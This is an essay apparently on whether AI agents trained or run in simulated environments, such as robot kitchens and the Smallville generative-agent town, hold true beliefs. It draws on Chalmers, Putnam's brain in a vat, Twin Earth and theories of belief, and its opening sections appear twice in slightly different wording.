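# Whether an AI system's beliefs about its environment are mostly true when its input is simulated

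## Simulated input and the question of true belief

An AI system has simulated input when a computer program, rather than a camera or microphone in the physical world, produces everything the system receives about its surroundings. Robotics researchers routinely use simulated input because trials on physical machines are slow and expensive. Nasiriany, Nasiriany and colleagues (2026), in *RoboCasa365*, built 2,500 simulated kitchens in which a simulated robot arm on wheels can practice washing dishes or brewing coffee. The program that runs such a kitchen is called a simulator. It computes the state of the simulated environment, sends the system its input and changes the environment in response to the system's output. The outer world is the world that contains the computer.

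Suppose a system in one of these simulated kitchens represents the cup as being on the table. An easy answer is that the system is mistaken, because there is no cup, only a processor doing arithmetic in a server room. On this view, the same goes for the table, the sink and the floor, so the system is mistaken about nearly everything it takes to be around it.

In *The Matrix as Metaphysics*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2003) argues that someone whose input has always come from a simulation has mostly correct beliefs about the world they live in, although he reports that the opposite had once seemed quite obvious to him. He argues that the things around them exist and are ultimately made of computation. This is surprising, but it doesn't mean that there are no tables, just as quantum mechanics didn't. His argument concerns people and a simulation of an entire world. Whether it also applies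 to an AI system is a separate question, because the system may have learned its concept of a cup outside the simulation, and the simulation may contain only a kitchen.

### The loop between system and simulator

Zhang, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions*, describe the simulation loop with two functions. At step t the environment has a state, s_t, which is a long list of numbers recording where each object is, how it is turned, and how far the robot's fingers have closed. An appearance model g turns the state into an observation, o_t = g(s_t), usually a camera image. The system receives the observation and outputs an action, a_t, such as a command to lower the arm. A dynamics model f then computes the next state from the current state and the action, s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t), and the loop repeats. Their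 simulator runs at 5 to 30 frames a second on one graphics chip.

Unlike a film, the input therefore responds to the system's actions. If the arm knocks the cup over, some of the numbers in s_t change and the next image shows the cup on its side. Chalmers describes the same loop in a matrix, his word for an artificially designed simulation of a world, but with a simulated body in the middle. The thinker receives as input whatever reaches the body's senses, and its output moves the body.

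The system receives the observation o_t but never the state s_t. The simulator keeps a complete record of where the cup is, so an experimenter can check the system's beliefs against that record. In Zhang and colleagues' physical trials, people judged whether the robot had succeeded, while in the simulated trials a program determined this directly from the state.

The input also leaves open what produces it. *AI in a vat* (Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri, 2025) defines an agent's interface as a set of probabilities, p(y_0, …, y_t | a_0, a_1, …), which give how likely each sequence of inputs y is, given each sequence of actions a. Very different machines can generate the same interface. A simulation of every atom in the kitchen might generate it, and so might a compressed simulation that omits whatever makes no difference to the agent. The paper also proves that a machine can generate the interface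 even if its only internal state is the record of all past actions and inputs, with no separate item for the cup. The agent cannot tell these machines apart, however intelligent it is. Yet it seems at least possible that its belief about the cup is true if one of them produces the input and false if another does.

### Belief, truth and reference

A belief is, roughly, a state that represents things as being a certain way and that the believer relies on in reasoning and acting. Whether AI systems have such states is a separate dispute. A belief is true if things are the way it represents them. Reference is the relation between a term or mental representation and the thing it is about. For example, the name "London" refers to London.

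Whether a belief is true depends on what it refers to. To find out whether the cup is on the table, one has to know which cup and which table. The easy answer, that the belief is false because there is no cup near the computer, assumes that the system's representation is about cups in the outer world. If the representation is about something the simulator computes, one has to check the belief against the state s_t, and it may well be true. The representation may also refer to nothing, in which case there is no cup for the belief to be right about.

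### The brain in a vat

Philosophers have long discussed a version of this question, now usually told as the story of a brain in a vat. A scientist keeps a living brain in a vat and wires it to a computer. The computer simulates a world, works out what a body in that world would sense, and stimulates the brain to match. The brain's motor signals go back into the simulation, and the brain notices nothing wrong. Rosas and colleagues credit the modern form of the story to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who published it in 1981, and trace it back to Descartes's evil demon. Putnam argued that if a brain had spent its whole life in a vat, it could not have the true thought that it was a brain in a vat, because of how thoughts refer to things.

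The location of an AI system's hardware is a bad reason for calling its beliefs about a simulated environment false. Much of the appeal of calling them false comes from picturing the scene from outside, where a brain that thinks it is walking in the sun is actually in a dark laboratory. Chalmers replies that the brain is in a dark room, but it does not follow that the person is. Suppose Descartes was right and people have minds made of ectoplasm, outside space. An angel inspecting someone's ectoplasm would find no sunlight falling on it, but would be wrong to conclude that the person was not out in the sun. Likewise, when an agent in the simulated kitchen represents the oven as hot, the temperature of its own processor is irrelevant. Chalmers's reply does not rule out a better reason for calling the belief false, which is that there may be no oven anywhere for it to be about.

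For people, the vat remains a thought experiment. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* points out that AI agents differ here.

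## Simulated input and the question of true belief

An AI system has simulated input when everything it receives about its surroundings comes from a computer program rather than from a camera or microphone in the physical world. Robotics researchers routinely use simulated input because trials on physical machines are slow and expensive. For *RoboCasa365*, Nasiriany, Nasiriany and colleagues (2026) built 2,500 simulated kitchens in which a simulated robot arm on wheels can practice washing dishes or brewing coffee. The program that runs such a kitchen, called a simulator, computes the state of an environment, sends the system its input and changes the environment in response to the system's output. The environment it computes is called the simulated environment, and the world that contains the computer is called the outer world.

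Suppose an AI system in a simulated kitchen believes that the cup is on the table. An easy answer is that this belief is false, because there is no cup, only a processor doing arithmetic in a server room. The same applies to the table, the sink and the floor, so on this view the system is mistaken about nearly everything it takes to be around it.

In *The Matrix as Metaphysics*, David Chalmers (2003) argues that someone whose input has always come from a simulation has mostly correct beliefs about the world they live in, although the opposite had seemed quite obvious to him. On his view, the things around them exist and are made of computation. This is surprising, but it no more shows that tables don't exist than quantum mechanics did. His argument concerns people in a simulation of an entire world. It is unclear whether it also applies to an AI system that is in a simulated kitchen with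 nothing beyond its walls and may have acquired its concept of a cup almost anywhere.

### The loop between system and simulator

Zhang, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions*, describe the simulation loop with two functions. The environment's state at step t, s_t, is a long list of numbers that give each object's position and orientation and how far the robot's fingers have closed. An appearance model g turns the state into an observation, o_t = g(s_t), usually a camera image. The system receives the observation and outputs an action, a_t, such as a command to lower the arm. A dynamics model f then computes the next state from the current state and the action, s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t). Their simulator runs at 5 to 30 frames a second on one graphics chip.

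So the input, unlike a film, depends on what the system does. If the arm knocks the cup over, some of the numbers in s_t change and the next image shows the cup on its side. Chalmers describes the same loop in a matrix, his word for an artificially designed simulation of a world, but with a simulated body between the thinker and that world. The thinker receives whatever reaches the body's senses, and the thinker's output moves the body.

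The system receives the observation o_t but never the simulator's state s_t. An experimenter can read that state, which includes a complete record of where the cup is, and use it to check the system's beliefs. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, people judged whether the robot had succeeded in the physical trials, while a program determined success directly from the state in the simulated ones.

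It also means that different systems could be producing the agent's input. In *AI in a vat*, Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025) define an agent's interface as the probabilities p(y_0, …, y_t | a_0, a_1, …) of each sequence of inputs y given each sequence of actions a. Very different machines can generate the same interface. A simulation of every atom in the kitchen might generate it, and so might a compressed simulation that omits whatever makes no difference to the agent. Rosas et al. prove that a machine can generate it even if its only internal state is the record of all past actions and inputs, with no separate item for the cup. The agent cannot tell these machines apart, however clever it is. Yet it seems at least possible that its belief about the cup is true if one of them produces the input and false if another does.

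### Belief, truth and reference

A belief is, roughly, a state that represents things as being a certain way and that the believer relies on in reasoning and acting. Whether AI systems have such states is a separate dispute. A belief is true if things are the way it represents them. Reference is the relation between a term or mental representation and the thing it is about, such as the relation between the name "London" and the city.

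Whether a belief is true depends on what it refers to. To find out whether the cup is on the table, one has to know which cup and which table. The easy answer, that the belief is false because there is no cup near the computer, is right only if the system's representation is about cups in the outer world. If it is about something the simulator computes, the belief has to be checked against the state s_t, and it may well be true. The representation may also be about nothing at all, in which case there is no cup for the belief to be right about.

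### The brain in a vat

Philosophers asked a version of this question long before anyone built simulated environments for robots. In the usual story, a scientist keeps a living brain in a vat and connects it to a computer. The computer simulates a world and stimulates the brain to match what a body in that world would sense. The brain's motor signals feed back into the simulation, and the brain notices nothing wrong. Rosas and colleagues credit the modern version to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who published it in 1981, and trace its roots to Descartes's evil demon. Putnam himself used an argument about reference to conclude that a lifelong brain in a vat could not have the true thought that it was one.

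A brain in a dark laboratory that thinks it is walking in the sun seems mistaken, largely because we picture the scene from outside. Chalmers grants that the brain is in a dark room but denies that the person is. Suppose Descartes was right and people have minds made of ectoplasm, outside space. An angel inspecting someone's ectoplasm would find no sunlight falling on it, but would be wrong to conclude that the person was not out in the sun. Similarly, when an agent in the simulated kitchen represents the oven as hot, the temperature of its own processor is irrelevant to whether that belief is true. A better reason for calling the belief false is that there may be no oven anywhere for it to be about.

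The brain in a vat is still a thought experiment for people, but a designer can choose to put an AI agent in a similar position. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) treats an agent's perception as a stream of bits, which a designer can in principle make identical whether it comes from a simulated environment or the real world.

### Three agents in one kitchen

What a representation is about may depend on where the system got it. As an example, three systems with different pasts are in the same simulated kitchen. They receive the same image, and each comes to represent that the cup is on the table.

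Agent A learned everything inside that simulator, by trial and error, and has never had input from anywhere else. Actual robot policies (trained programs that turn a robot's observations into actions) are rarely so isolated from the outside world. Three of the four methods that Nasiriany and colleagues compared started from publicly released models. All four learned from demonstrations by people, who steered the simulated robot and knew what a cup is. Even the simulated kitchens have floor plans based on 50 American homes that were on the market. Agent A is also more capable than those policies. The best of them completed 43 percent of single-skill tasks and 4.4 percent of the multi-step tasks that were missing from its training.

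Agent B is a language model that was trained on human writing, including a great deal of text about cups, before it got a simulated body in the kitchen. According to *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024), a language-model agent with purposes in a virtual world would have to act on the objects there in ways that served its goals, not only converse. Agent B does this when it is asked for tea and fetches the cup.

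Agent C had only controlled a robot in physical kitchens before someone switched its input to the simulator without notice. This is close to existing practice. Zhang and colleagues trained their policies only on data from a physical robot, scanned its workspace with a phone and ran the policies in a simulation made from the scan. *PolaRiS* (2025) describes simulated environments for the same purpose, testing general-purpose policies that learned from real-world data. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, policies that did well on the physical robot also tended to do well in simulation. This makes simulation useful for testing, but it also suggests that we can learn little from a policy's behavior about what its representations are about.

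Chalmers does not defend Agent C's beliefs. He considers a person who was connected to a simulation only yesterday and now seems to be gambling in Las Vegas. He holds that this person's belief about being in a casino is false because their idea of Las Vegas comes from the world outside the simulation. If his view extends to machines, A can be right about a cup and C wrong, even when both receive exactly the same picture. B is harder to judge because its idea of a cup comes from people who drank out of physical cups, but every cup it has ever handled is simulated.

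### Connected to a simulation, or part of it

All three agents are connected to the simulation without being part of it. Each runs as a separate program, perhaps on a separate machine, that exchanges observations and actions with the simulator. In *Can We Prove the World Isn't a Simulation?*, a Nautilus excerpt from his book *Reality+*, Chalmers calls a biological being outside the simulation but connected to it a biosim. He calls a being whose brain the simulator computes along with everything else a pure sim. He counts both as living in a simulation because both get their inputs from it and send their outputs to it. Agents A, B and C are not biological, but like a biosim they are outside the simulation and connected to it. A pure sim version of them would run on a simulated computer in the simulated kitchen, and the same dynamics that move the cup would also drive the computer's chips.

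The difference hardly affects beliefs about the cup, but it does affect beliefs the agent may have about itself. Chalmers (1990), in *How Cartesian Dualism Might Have Been True*, imagined creatures whose thinking runs on a program separate from the physics of their environment. If they looked inside their own heads, they would find an empty box and reasonably conclude that their minds were not part of the physical world around them. Agent A is in the same position. If it believed that its thinking went on inside the simulated robot, it would be wrong, even if it were right about every object in the kitchen.

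### What "mostly true" ranges over

Some beliefs would be true in any simulation, however deceptive, such as the belief that two and two make four or that there are no unicorns. Chalmers therefore restricts the question to beliefs that concern the external world, cannot be justified by reasoning alone, and make a positive claim, meaning one that could not be true if the world were empty. "The cup is on the table" qualifies, but "There is no elephant in the kitchen" does not, because it would be true even if there were no kitchen. An environment belief is an ordinary belief about the surroundings that meets these conditions.

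"Mostly" is imprecise because nobody has a good way of counting beliefs. An agent that sees a cup on a table perhaps also believes that the cup is above the floor, that it is smaller than the fridge, and that the table is holding something up. One could list such consequences forever and inflate the count of either true or false beliefs. The word is still useful because the errors in question occur together. If the agent's representations of objects are about nothing, then none of its beliefs about cups, tables and sinks are true. If they are about things the simulator computes, the agent makes only the usual mistakes, such as taking a bowl for a cup in bad light.

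Some cases fall between mostly true and mostly false. Chalmers (2024), in *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously*, makes his main claim about a perfect simulation, one that reproduces a whole universe with great fidelity, and leaves room for narrower doubts about small or deceptive ones. In a simulation of only a kitchen, for example, an agent may be wrong that there is a street outside the window but right about the cup in the room. Saying which kinds of belief fail in such a case is more informative than guessing at a percentage.

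### Truth, knowledge and beliefs about the simulation

A belief can be true without being knowledge. Suppose the simulator keeps sending Agent A an old image while another simulated robot takes the cup off the table and puts it back. A's belief that the cup is on the table is then true (assuming it is about the simulated cup), but only by luck.

The brain in a vat is best known as a threat to knowledge. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Brain in a Vat Argument* presents the reasoning that anyone who knows some ordinary fact also knows that they are not a brain in a vat, but nobody knows that they are not a brain in a vat, so nobody knows the ordinary fact. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Brains in a Vat*, the support for the second premise is that a person's experience would be the same if they were a brain in a vat.

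In *Précis of Reality+*, Chalmers agrees that people cannot know they are not in a simulation. He denies that this leaves them ignorant of the external world, because he thinks most ordinary beliefs would be true in a simulation too. In 2003, however, he said he had argued only that such beliefs would be true, though he was inclined to think that people in a simulation would also have knowledge if people outside one do. Separating truth from knowledge is useful for AI systems because a developer can ask whether Agent A's picture of the kitchen is correct without first settling whether A has good enough grounds for it.

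Beliefs about the kitchen also differ from status beliefs, which are about whether the surroundings are simulated, a test or real. Agent A might be right about every object in the room and have no view about simulators. Agent B might suspect a simulation because the fruit looks waxy and still be wrong about where the cup is. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* describes an agent that has a fairly complete picture of the world, including its simulations, but is still unsure whether it is one of the simulated agents.

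The two kinds of belief are not always independent. Chalmers calls a hypothesis skeptical with respect to a belief if nobody can rule the hypothesis out with certainty and anyone who accepted it would give up the belief. If he is right about lifelong simulations, Agent A could learn that its input has always come from a simulator and keep its belief about the cup. But if Agent C learned of the switch, it would have to stop believing that there was a cup on the table in the kitchen where it works.

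## Belief in AI systems

Agents A, B and C can be right or wrong about the cup only if they have beliefs about it. Philosophers disagree about whether AI systems have beliefs. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) surveys views that range from dismissing talk of a language model's beliefs as a category error to holding that anyone who grants that a model answers questions must also grant that it has beliefs and intentions. Most of that dispute concerns chatbots. It is arguably easier to attribute beliefs to an agent that moves around a simulated place and changes things in it.

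### The agents of Smallville

*Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulated town called Smallville with 25 inhabitants. Each inhabitant is a language agent, a language model inside a larger program that lets it observe, remember, plan and act. A server records each agent's location and each object's state. At every time step, it sends each agent English descriptions of whatever is within a set visual range, such as that the refrigerator is empty.

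The program stores these observations in the agent's memory stream, a dated list of English sentences. The list soon grows too long to show to the model in full, so the program scores each memory on how recently the agent used it, how important the model rated it and how closely it relates to the current situation. It adds up the scores and gives the model the memories with the highest totals. Two or three times per simulated day, the agent also reflects. The model reads the 100 latest memories and draws more general conclusions, for example that an agent called Klaus is dedicated to his research. The model also writes a plan for the day and breaks it down into steps of 5 to 15 minutes. Without a plan, the model had Klaus eat lunch at noon, at 12:30 and at one. The program stores reflections and plans in the memory stream too.

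Much of the resulting behavior looks like belief, including false belief. When a user set a stove's state to "burning", the agent whose breakfast was on it turned it off and started cooking again. Each agent has its own map of the town, which goes out of date when the agent leaves an area, so an agent may still treat a stove as off when the server records it as burning. A few agents walked into shops after closing time. One described a neighbor called Adam Smith as the author of *The Wealth of Nations*. That is true of the 18th-century economist in the model's training text but not of the neighbor, and an agent that had learned everything inside Smallville could not have made the mistake.

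Park and colleagues say in a footnote that they are using shorthand when they describe agents as doing things. They compare the agents to animated Disney characters and say that the agents don't have genuine agency. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, argue that these same agents have beliefs and desires on almost every leading theory of belief and desire.

### What it takes to have a belief

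According to dispositionalism, to believe something is to be disposed to act, and in some versions to think, in certain ways. In the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's version, someone who believes that the cup is on the table is disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy their desires if the cup were on the table and their other beliefs were true. Agent A meets this condition if it reaches toward the table when its task calls for the cup, and would have reached toward the shelf if it had seen the cup there. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accept that even a simple system trained by trial and error could have beliefs in this sense. Their main example is the Smallville agent Isabella, whose initial description included a wish to give a Valentine's Day party. Isabella invited others and got help decorating the cafe. Twelve agents heard about the party and five came.

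Stalnaker's definition doesn't require the cup to be made of china. As a result, Agent A can easily have beliefs, but its dispositions may not determine whether its belief is about a china cup or a computed one. Reaching toward the table would serve A equally well in a world with either kind.

Some dispositionalists, such as Eric Schwitzgebel, include dispositions to have conscious experiences in their account of belief. On his view, a system that had all the other dispositions but no consciousness would be a borderline believer. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini doubt that consciousness belongs in an account of belief. They argue that if aliens made contact, we could know that the aliens had beliefs while still wondering whether they were conscious. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) similarly treats belief and consciousness differently. It argues that everyday practice gives us some reason, which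 further evidence could defeat, to credit language models with beliefs and desires, but that attributing consciousness to them calls for greater caution.

Interpretationism, whose best-known defenders are Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, is the view that to have beliefs is to be best understood, from one's behavior, as having them. A thermometer can be described as believing that it is warm, but Dennett requires that the description explain the thing better than treating it as a physical object or an artifact would, and for a thermometer it doesn't. For Isabella it arguably does, because the agent's many conversations have little in common apart from the party. Interpreters also tend to assume that whatever they are interpreting has mostly true beliefs, which will matter for what its terms refer to.

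Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, turned the interpretationist idea into an experiment. One of their three tasks used transcripts of Werewolf, a game in which the players try to work out which of them is secretly the werewolf. They put 16 different prompts to a model about each of 500 cases. Some prompts asked how likely it was that a certain player was the werewolf, and others asked the model to decide something, such as whether to vote the player out or take a bet. Smolin and Wilder then supposed that a single number z between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief, lay behind all 16 answers. For a yes-or-no decision j, they assumed

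logit Pr(a_j = 1 | z) = α_j + β_j · logit(z), with β_j > 0,

where a_j = 1 means that the model says yes and logit(p) is log(p / (1 − p)). A higher z always makes a yes more likely. Prompts can differ only in how high z has to be before the model tends to say yes, and in how sharply its answer then changes.

A single number, z, predicted the answers of the most capable models well, which would not be possible if those answers had no consistent pattern. Smolin and Wilder estimated z from the answers about probability and used it to predict the decisions, then did the reverse. Across the three tasks, the predictions typically put cases in the right order 80 to 95 percent of the time. Adding a second number made no detectable difference. Weaker models were much harder to predict, and they often answered differently when the same choice was presented as a bet.

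This is good evidence that strong models meet the interpretationist's condition, at least for one-off decisions. The Werewolf task is especially relevant because the werewolf's identity is a fact about a game. Smolin and Wilder point out that a skeptic could accept all their results and still deny that the models believe anything. Their results are also less favorable for early models, and Smallville ran on a version of GPT-3.5. Much of its agents' consistency seems to come from the program around the model. When Park and colleagues cut off one agent's access to its memories, the agent denied knowing an acquaintance whom it could otherwise describe.

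It can also be hard to tell whether a language model believes something or is role-playing. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) uses much the same predictive notion of belief, but warns that language models readily take a description of a situation as an instruction to role-play. Suppose Agent B gets a description of the kitchen and fetches the cup. It may believe that there is a cup, or it may be playing the role of someone who does, and the two interpretations predict the same behavior as long as it stays in the role. Agent A is easier to interpret in this respect because it has no training in role-play.

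Representationalism holds that to believe something is to have an internal representation with that content and the right causal powers. Jerry Fodor's version requires states that can be true or false, that cause things, and that mostly obey the generalizations of common sense, such as that people who want something tend to do what they think will get it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini find all this in Smallville, where an agent's beliefs are sentences in a file that can be true or false, and the agent acts differently depending on which sentences are there. Some philosophers hold that all thinking takes place in an inner language, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini write that in these agents the language is English.

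Agent A doesn't store sentences, so its beliefs would have to be states of its network. According to Millière and Buckner, philosophers usually require that such a state carries information about something, that the system uses that information, and that the state can be wrong. Suppose a state in a frog's brain responds to flies and occasionally to bees. If it represents whatever triggers it, then it represents flies-or-bees and is never wrong. Philosophers usually solve this problem by saying that the state represents what evolution or learning gave it the function of detecting. Agent A's states could be wrong in this sense. If training kept a state because it helped A find simulated cups, then the state is wrong when a bowl triggers it in bad light.

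Goldstein and Levinstein argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that language models' internal states satisfy the main conditions for representing the world. They leave open whether chatbots also have the stable dispositions to act that belief requires. A language agent's memories and plans help give it such dispositions.

Psychofunctionalism, which defines belief by its role in the best scientific account of human cognition, may well exclude all these agents. Under this theory, a machine that works differently inside from a human might have no beliefs, however sensibly it behaved. Critics call this chauvinistic. The theory gives no special reason to doubt that agents in simulations have beliefs, because it would exclude a robot in a physical kitchen on the same grounds.

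### Whether a simulated setting rules out belief

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that it is hard to defend granting beliefs to the robot in the physical kitchen while denying them to an agent in a simulated environment. An ordinary person placed in a simulation would surely still have beliefs and desires. The states that function as that person's beliefs would respond to perceptions of the simulated environment and lead to actions that affect it. States with those connections can therefore function as beliefs, and an AI system's states may have the same connections.

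This argument is convincing, but it doesn't fully cover Agent A. A person who enters a simulation brings along beliefs from outside, and a critic could say that the states they form inside count as beliefs only because of that past. To cover A, the premise has to be about someone who has never been outside the simulation. It still seems right. Such a person would remember where they had left the cup, be surprised to find it gone and go looking for it, and it would be strange to insist that they had no opinion about where it was. The argument shows that a simulated setting doesn't prevent belief, but not that any particular agent has beliefs or that those beliefs are true. Chalmers's newcomer to the simulated Las Vegas, for example, has a false belief.

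Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also recognize that the argument may prove too much. They imagine a novelist who gives each character a full set of beliefs and desires and specifies their world completely. She then works out, step by step, what each character would do, given what they believe, want and see, and how the objects around them would change under that world's laws of nature. She is running a simulation in her head. If states inside a simulation can be beliefs, her characters seem to have beliefs, but hardly anyone thinks they do.

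Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini tentatively reply that only real things can have beliefs, and they explain what this requires with a marionette. A puppeteer could make a marionette behave in a very complicated way, but even an interpretationist would probably not credit it with beliefs. They suggest that this is because the explanation of everything the marionette does includes the puppeteer's thoughts about what it does. A system can have beliefs only if its behavior can be explained without someone else's thoughts about that behavior. The novelist's characters fail this test, and on their account Microsoft does too. If Microsoft sues Google, a lawyer has to file the papers, and the explanation of the filing includes the lawyer's beliefs about what Microsoft is doing.

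The test gives sensible results in the simulated kitchen. While a person steers the robot to record a demonstration, the robot is a marionette, because the person chooses its movements. When a trained policy later controls the robot, no person is choosing its next movement. The people who trained the policy had ideas about what it should learn, but the network and the image it has just received are enough to explain why the arm moves left at a given moment.

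Smallville is a less clear case than Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest. The program gives the language model a description of an agent, such as John, and prompts the model to say whether and how John should react to what he has just seen. When an agent uses the coffee machine, the program has the model say what happens to the machine. This is very close to how a novelist works. If the model has thoughts about John, then John's behavior depends on the model's thoughts about it, and John is only a character.

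Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini could answer in two ways. First, they compare the language model to the agent's cerebral cortex, which would make the model's thoughts about John part of John's own thinking. Second, they doubt that a language model on its own has stable enough desires to count as an agent, in which case it would not be a puppeteer with thoughts of its own. The comparison with a cortex is strained when the same model serves 25 agents and also determines what the coffee machine does. The doubt about models on their own has become harder to sustain, because Smolin and Wilder found that strong models behave as if they had beliefs even without an agent program around them. Agent A avoids the problem because its network controls the arm directly and nobody asks it what some character would do.

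### Objections from language

Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, discusses how we should use the word "belief", and says explicitly that he is not making a claim about what language models really are. He thinks the word applies most naturally to people and other animals, which engage with the world, find things out and change what they do as a result. A person asked whether a nearby pot is full of water can look inside, but a simple chatbot can't, because it does not inhabit the world its users share. Shanahan is happy to say loosely that a chatbot thinks something, but not to apply the word "belief" to it in the full sense.

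Shanahan becomes less cautious as systems gain the ability to see, to act in more ways and finally to control a body. He counts an avatar in a 3D game-like world as a body, as well as a physical robot. Agent B can go and look in the simulated pot, but it is less clear whether the pot is in a world that B shares with us. We can watch it on a screen, and Smallville's users could enter the town as one of its inhabitants, but nobody outside the simulation can drink the water. On Shanahan's view, we can speak of B's beliefs with fewer caveats than a chatbot's, though perhaps still with some.

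An argument about meaning more directly threatens the claim that Smallville's agents have beliefs. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini consider it clear that the English sentences in an agent's memory can be true or false. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that a sentence has a literal meaning only if whoever produces it has certain intentions, and that language models lack them. They give the example of a woman, Sita, who says that a bat is stuck in the window. Her intention determines whether she has said something about an animal or about sports equipment, even if all her listeners misunderstand her. They argue that the same is true of unambiguous words, because any string of marks could belong to endlessly many possible languages. If they are right, the sentence "the stove is burning" in an agent's memory is neither true nor false,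 so it is not a belief by Fodor's standard.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument that language models lack intentions is weaker than their argument that speakers need them. They point out that a model receives text as numbered tokens, and that "bat" gets the same number whichever kind of bat the text is about. But the model only starts with these numbers. As Goldstein and Levinstein explain, it then revises its representation of each word, layer by layer, in light of the surrounding words. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also argue that a system trained to predict tokens could have beliefs only about tokens. Millière and Buckner consider it a fallacy to infer from how a model was trained that predicting tokens is all it does.

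The sentences in Smallville also have a function that a chatbot's sentences lack. An agent receives a sentence about a stove in the kitchen because the server's record places a stove there, and the agent's next action can change that record. Park and colleagues set up this correspondence, and Millière and Buckner allow that designers' intentions might give some artificial systems' states their function. The sentences might then get their meaning from people, much as a map does. Agent A's case does not depend on this, since Agent A has never produced a sentence.

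### Quasi-beliefs and truth

Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, proposes a way to discuss what AI systems believe without first settling whether they really believe anything. A system has a quasi-belief that the cup is on the table if its behavior can be appropriately interpreted as showing that it believes this. Interpretationists define belief itself this way, but Chalmers does not claim that the definition captures what belief is. He admits that quasi-beliefs are easy to have. Even a robot vacuum cleaner with a map has quasi-beliefs about the shape of the apartment.

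A quasi-belief can be true or false whether or not the machine has a mind. If someone moves the sofa, the vacuum cleaner's quasi-belief about where it can drive may become false. One can likewise check Agent A's quasi-belief about the cup against the simulator's state. People who deny that machines have beliefs can therefore still ask whether an agent with simulated input is mostly wrong.

However, two interpreters may predict A's movements equally well but disagree about whether its quasi-beliefs are about china cups or about things in the simulator, and so about whether those quasi-beliefs are mostly true. A representationalist can try to settle this by looking at what causes A's internal states and what they are for. For quasi-beliefs, the answer depends on what makes an interpretation "appropriate".

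A claim about an AI system's beliefs must also specify which entity holds them. Chalmers argues that we talk to a virtual entity tied to a particular conversation and its memory, not to the model or the hardware. This fits Smallville, a simulated town where agents that run on the same model disagree about who should be mayor. Smolin and Wilder found something similar when they had models reason about a case several times before giving a probability. Typically, about half of the variation in the answers came from which line of reasoning the model happened to follow.

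If an AI system can have a good or bad life, how good that life is may depend partly on whether the system's beliefs are true. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that artificial systems can have knowledge because they can form beliefs by reliable methods. They also consider theories of wellbeing on which certain things are good for someone whether or not they enjoy them. Knowledge is usually one of these things, and nobody can know what is false. If nearly all of Agent A's beliefs about the kitchen are false, it has almost no knowledge of its surroundings, however carefully it reasons. It would then lack something good that a robot with the same input in a physical kitchen could have, and neither system could tell whether it had this knowledge.

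## Reference: what a system's terms pick out in a simulation

Suppose that Agent A, which learned everything it knows inside one simulator, has beliefs. A has no language, so "cup" here stands for whatever internal state it uses to keep track of cups. Suppose also that a technician has left a mug on a table in the server room. If A's "cup" refers to cups in the outer world, its belief that the cup is on the table might be true because of that mug, and would become false when the technician picked up the mug. Yet A would never reach for the mug and could not knock it over with its arm. If A's "cup" refers to something the simulator computes, whether the belief is true depends only on the state s_t.

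The second reading sounds far more sensible, but it needs an argument. Hilary Putnam's work suggests one based on what causes people to use their words, and Donald Davidson's suggests one based on what anyone has to assume to interpret those words.

### Twin Earth

Putnam's thought experiment from the 1970s concerns a distant planet, Twin Earth, that has a duplicate of everyone on Earth. The only difference is that the clear liquid in its rivers is a compound called XYZ instead of H2O. The experiment is set several centuries ago, when nobody on either planet could tell the two liquids apart. Oscar on Earth and his duplicate, Twin Oscar, are alike on the inside, but when Oscar says "water" he is talking about H2O, and Twin Oscar is talking about XYZ. If Oscar landed on Twin Earth, pointed at a lake and said "That's water", he would be wrong, even though Twin Oscar would be right if he said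 the same thing about that lake.

Twin Earth is the best-known argument for semantic externalism, the view that what a term or thought is about depends partly on the thinker's surroundings and history. On the causal theory of reference, Oscar's word "water" is about H2O because his use of it traces back to H2O. Names seem to work similarly. Chalmers imagines a duplicate of himself who looks at a duplicate of his colleague Terry and thinks "that's Terry". The duplicate isn't making a mistake about the original Terry, whom he has never met.

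John Searle disputed Putnam's verdict, arguing that people who discovered XYZ could just as well decide that both liquids were water. His argument is even more tempting for "cup", since cups can be china, steel or paper.

### Putnam's argument about the vat

In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), Putnam asks what the words of a lifelong brain in a vat refer to. He first describes an ant that crawls across sand and happens to trace a likeness of Winston Churchill. The ant has not drawn Churchill, because it has no connection to him and a likeness alone is not enough. The usual vat story includes a scientist, but in Putnam's version the universe consists of brains and the automatic machinery that tends them, so nobody outside the simulation could have taught the brains any words.

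His argument can be set out in five steps:

1. A word such as "brain" refers to a kind of thing only if the speaker's use of it has the right causal connection to things of that kind.
2. A lifelong envatted being's use of "brain" has no such connection to biological brains, and its use of "vat" has none to vats. Part of a computation prompts those uses.
3. So its words "brain" and "vat" do not refer to brains and vats. If they refer to anything, they refer to what plays the part of brains and vats in the simulation.
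4. The being is not a brain in a vat within the simulation, where it has a whole body and may be out for a walk.
5. So when it thinks "I am a brain in a vat", its thought is false.

Someone who has never been in a vat would also be wrong to think "I am a brain in a vat", but for a different reason.

A brain produces all of the being's thoughts, including those about trees and the weather, so that role can't be what makes the word "brain" in particular refer to brains. This explains the second step, which can seem odd because the being is itself a brain.

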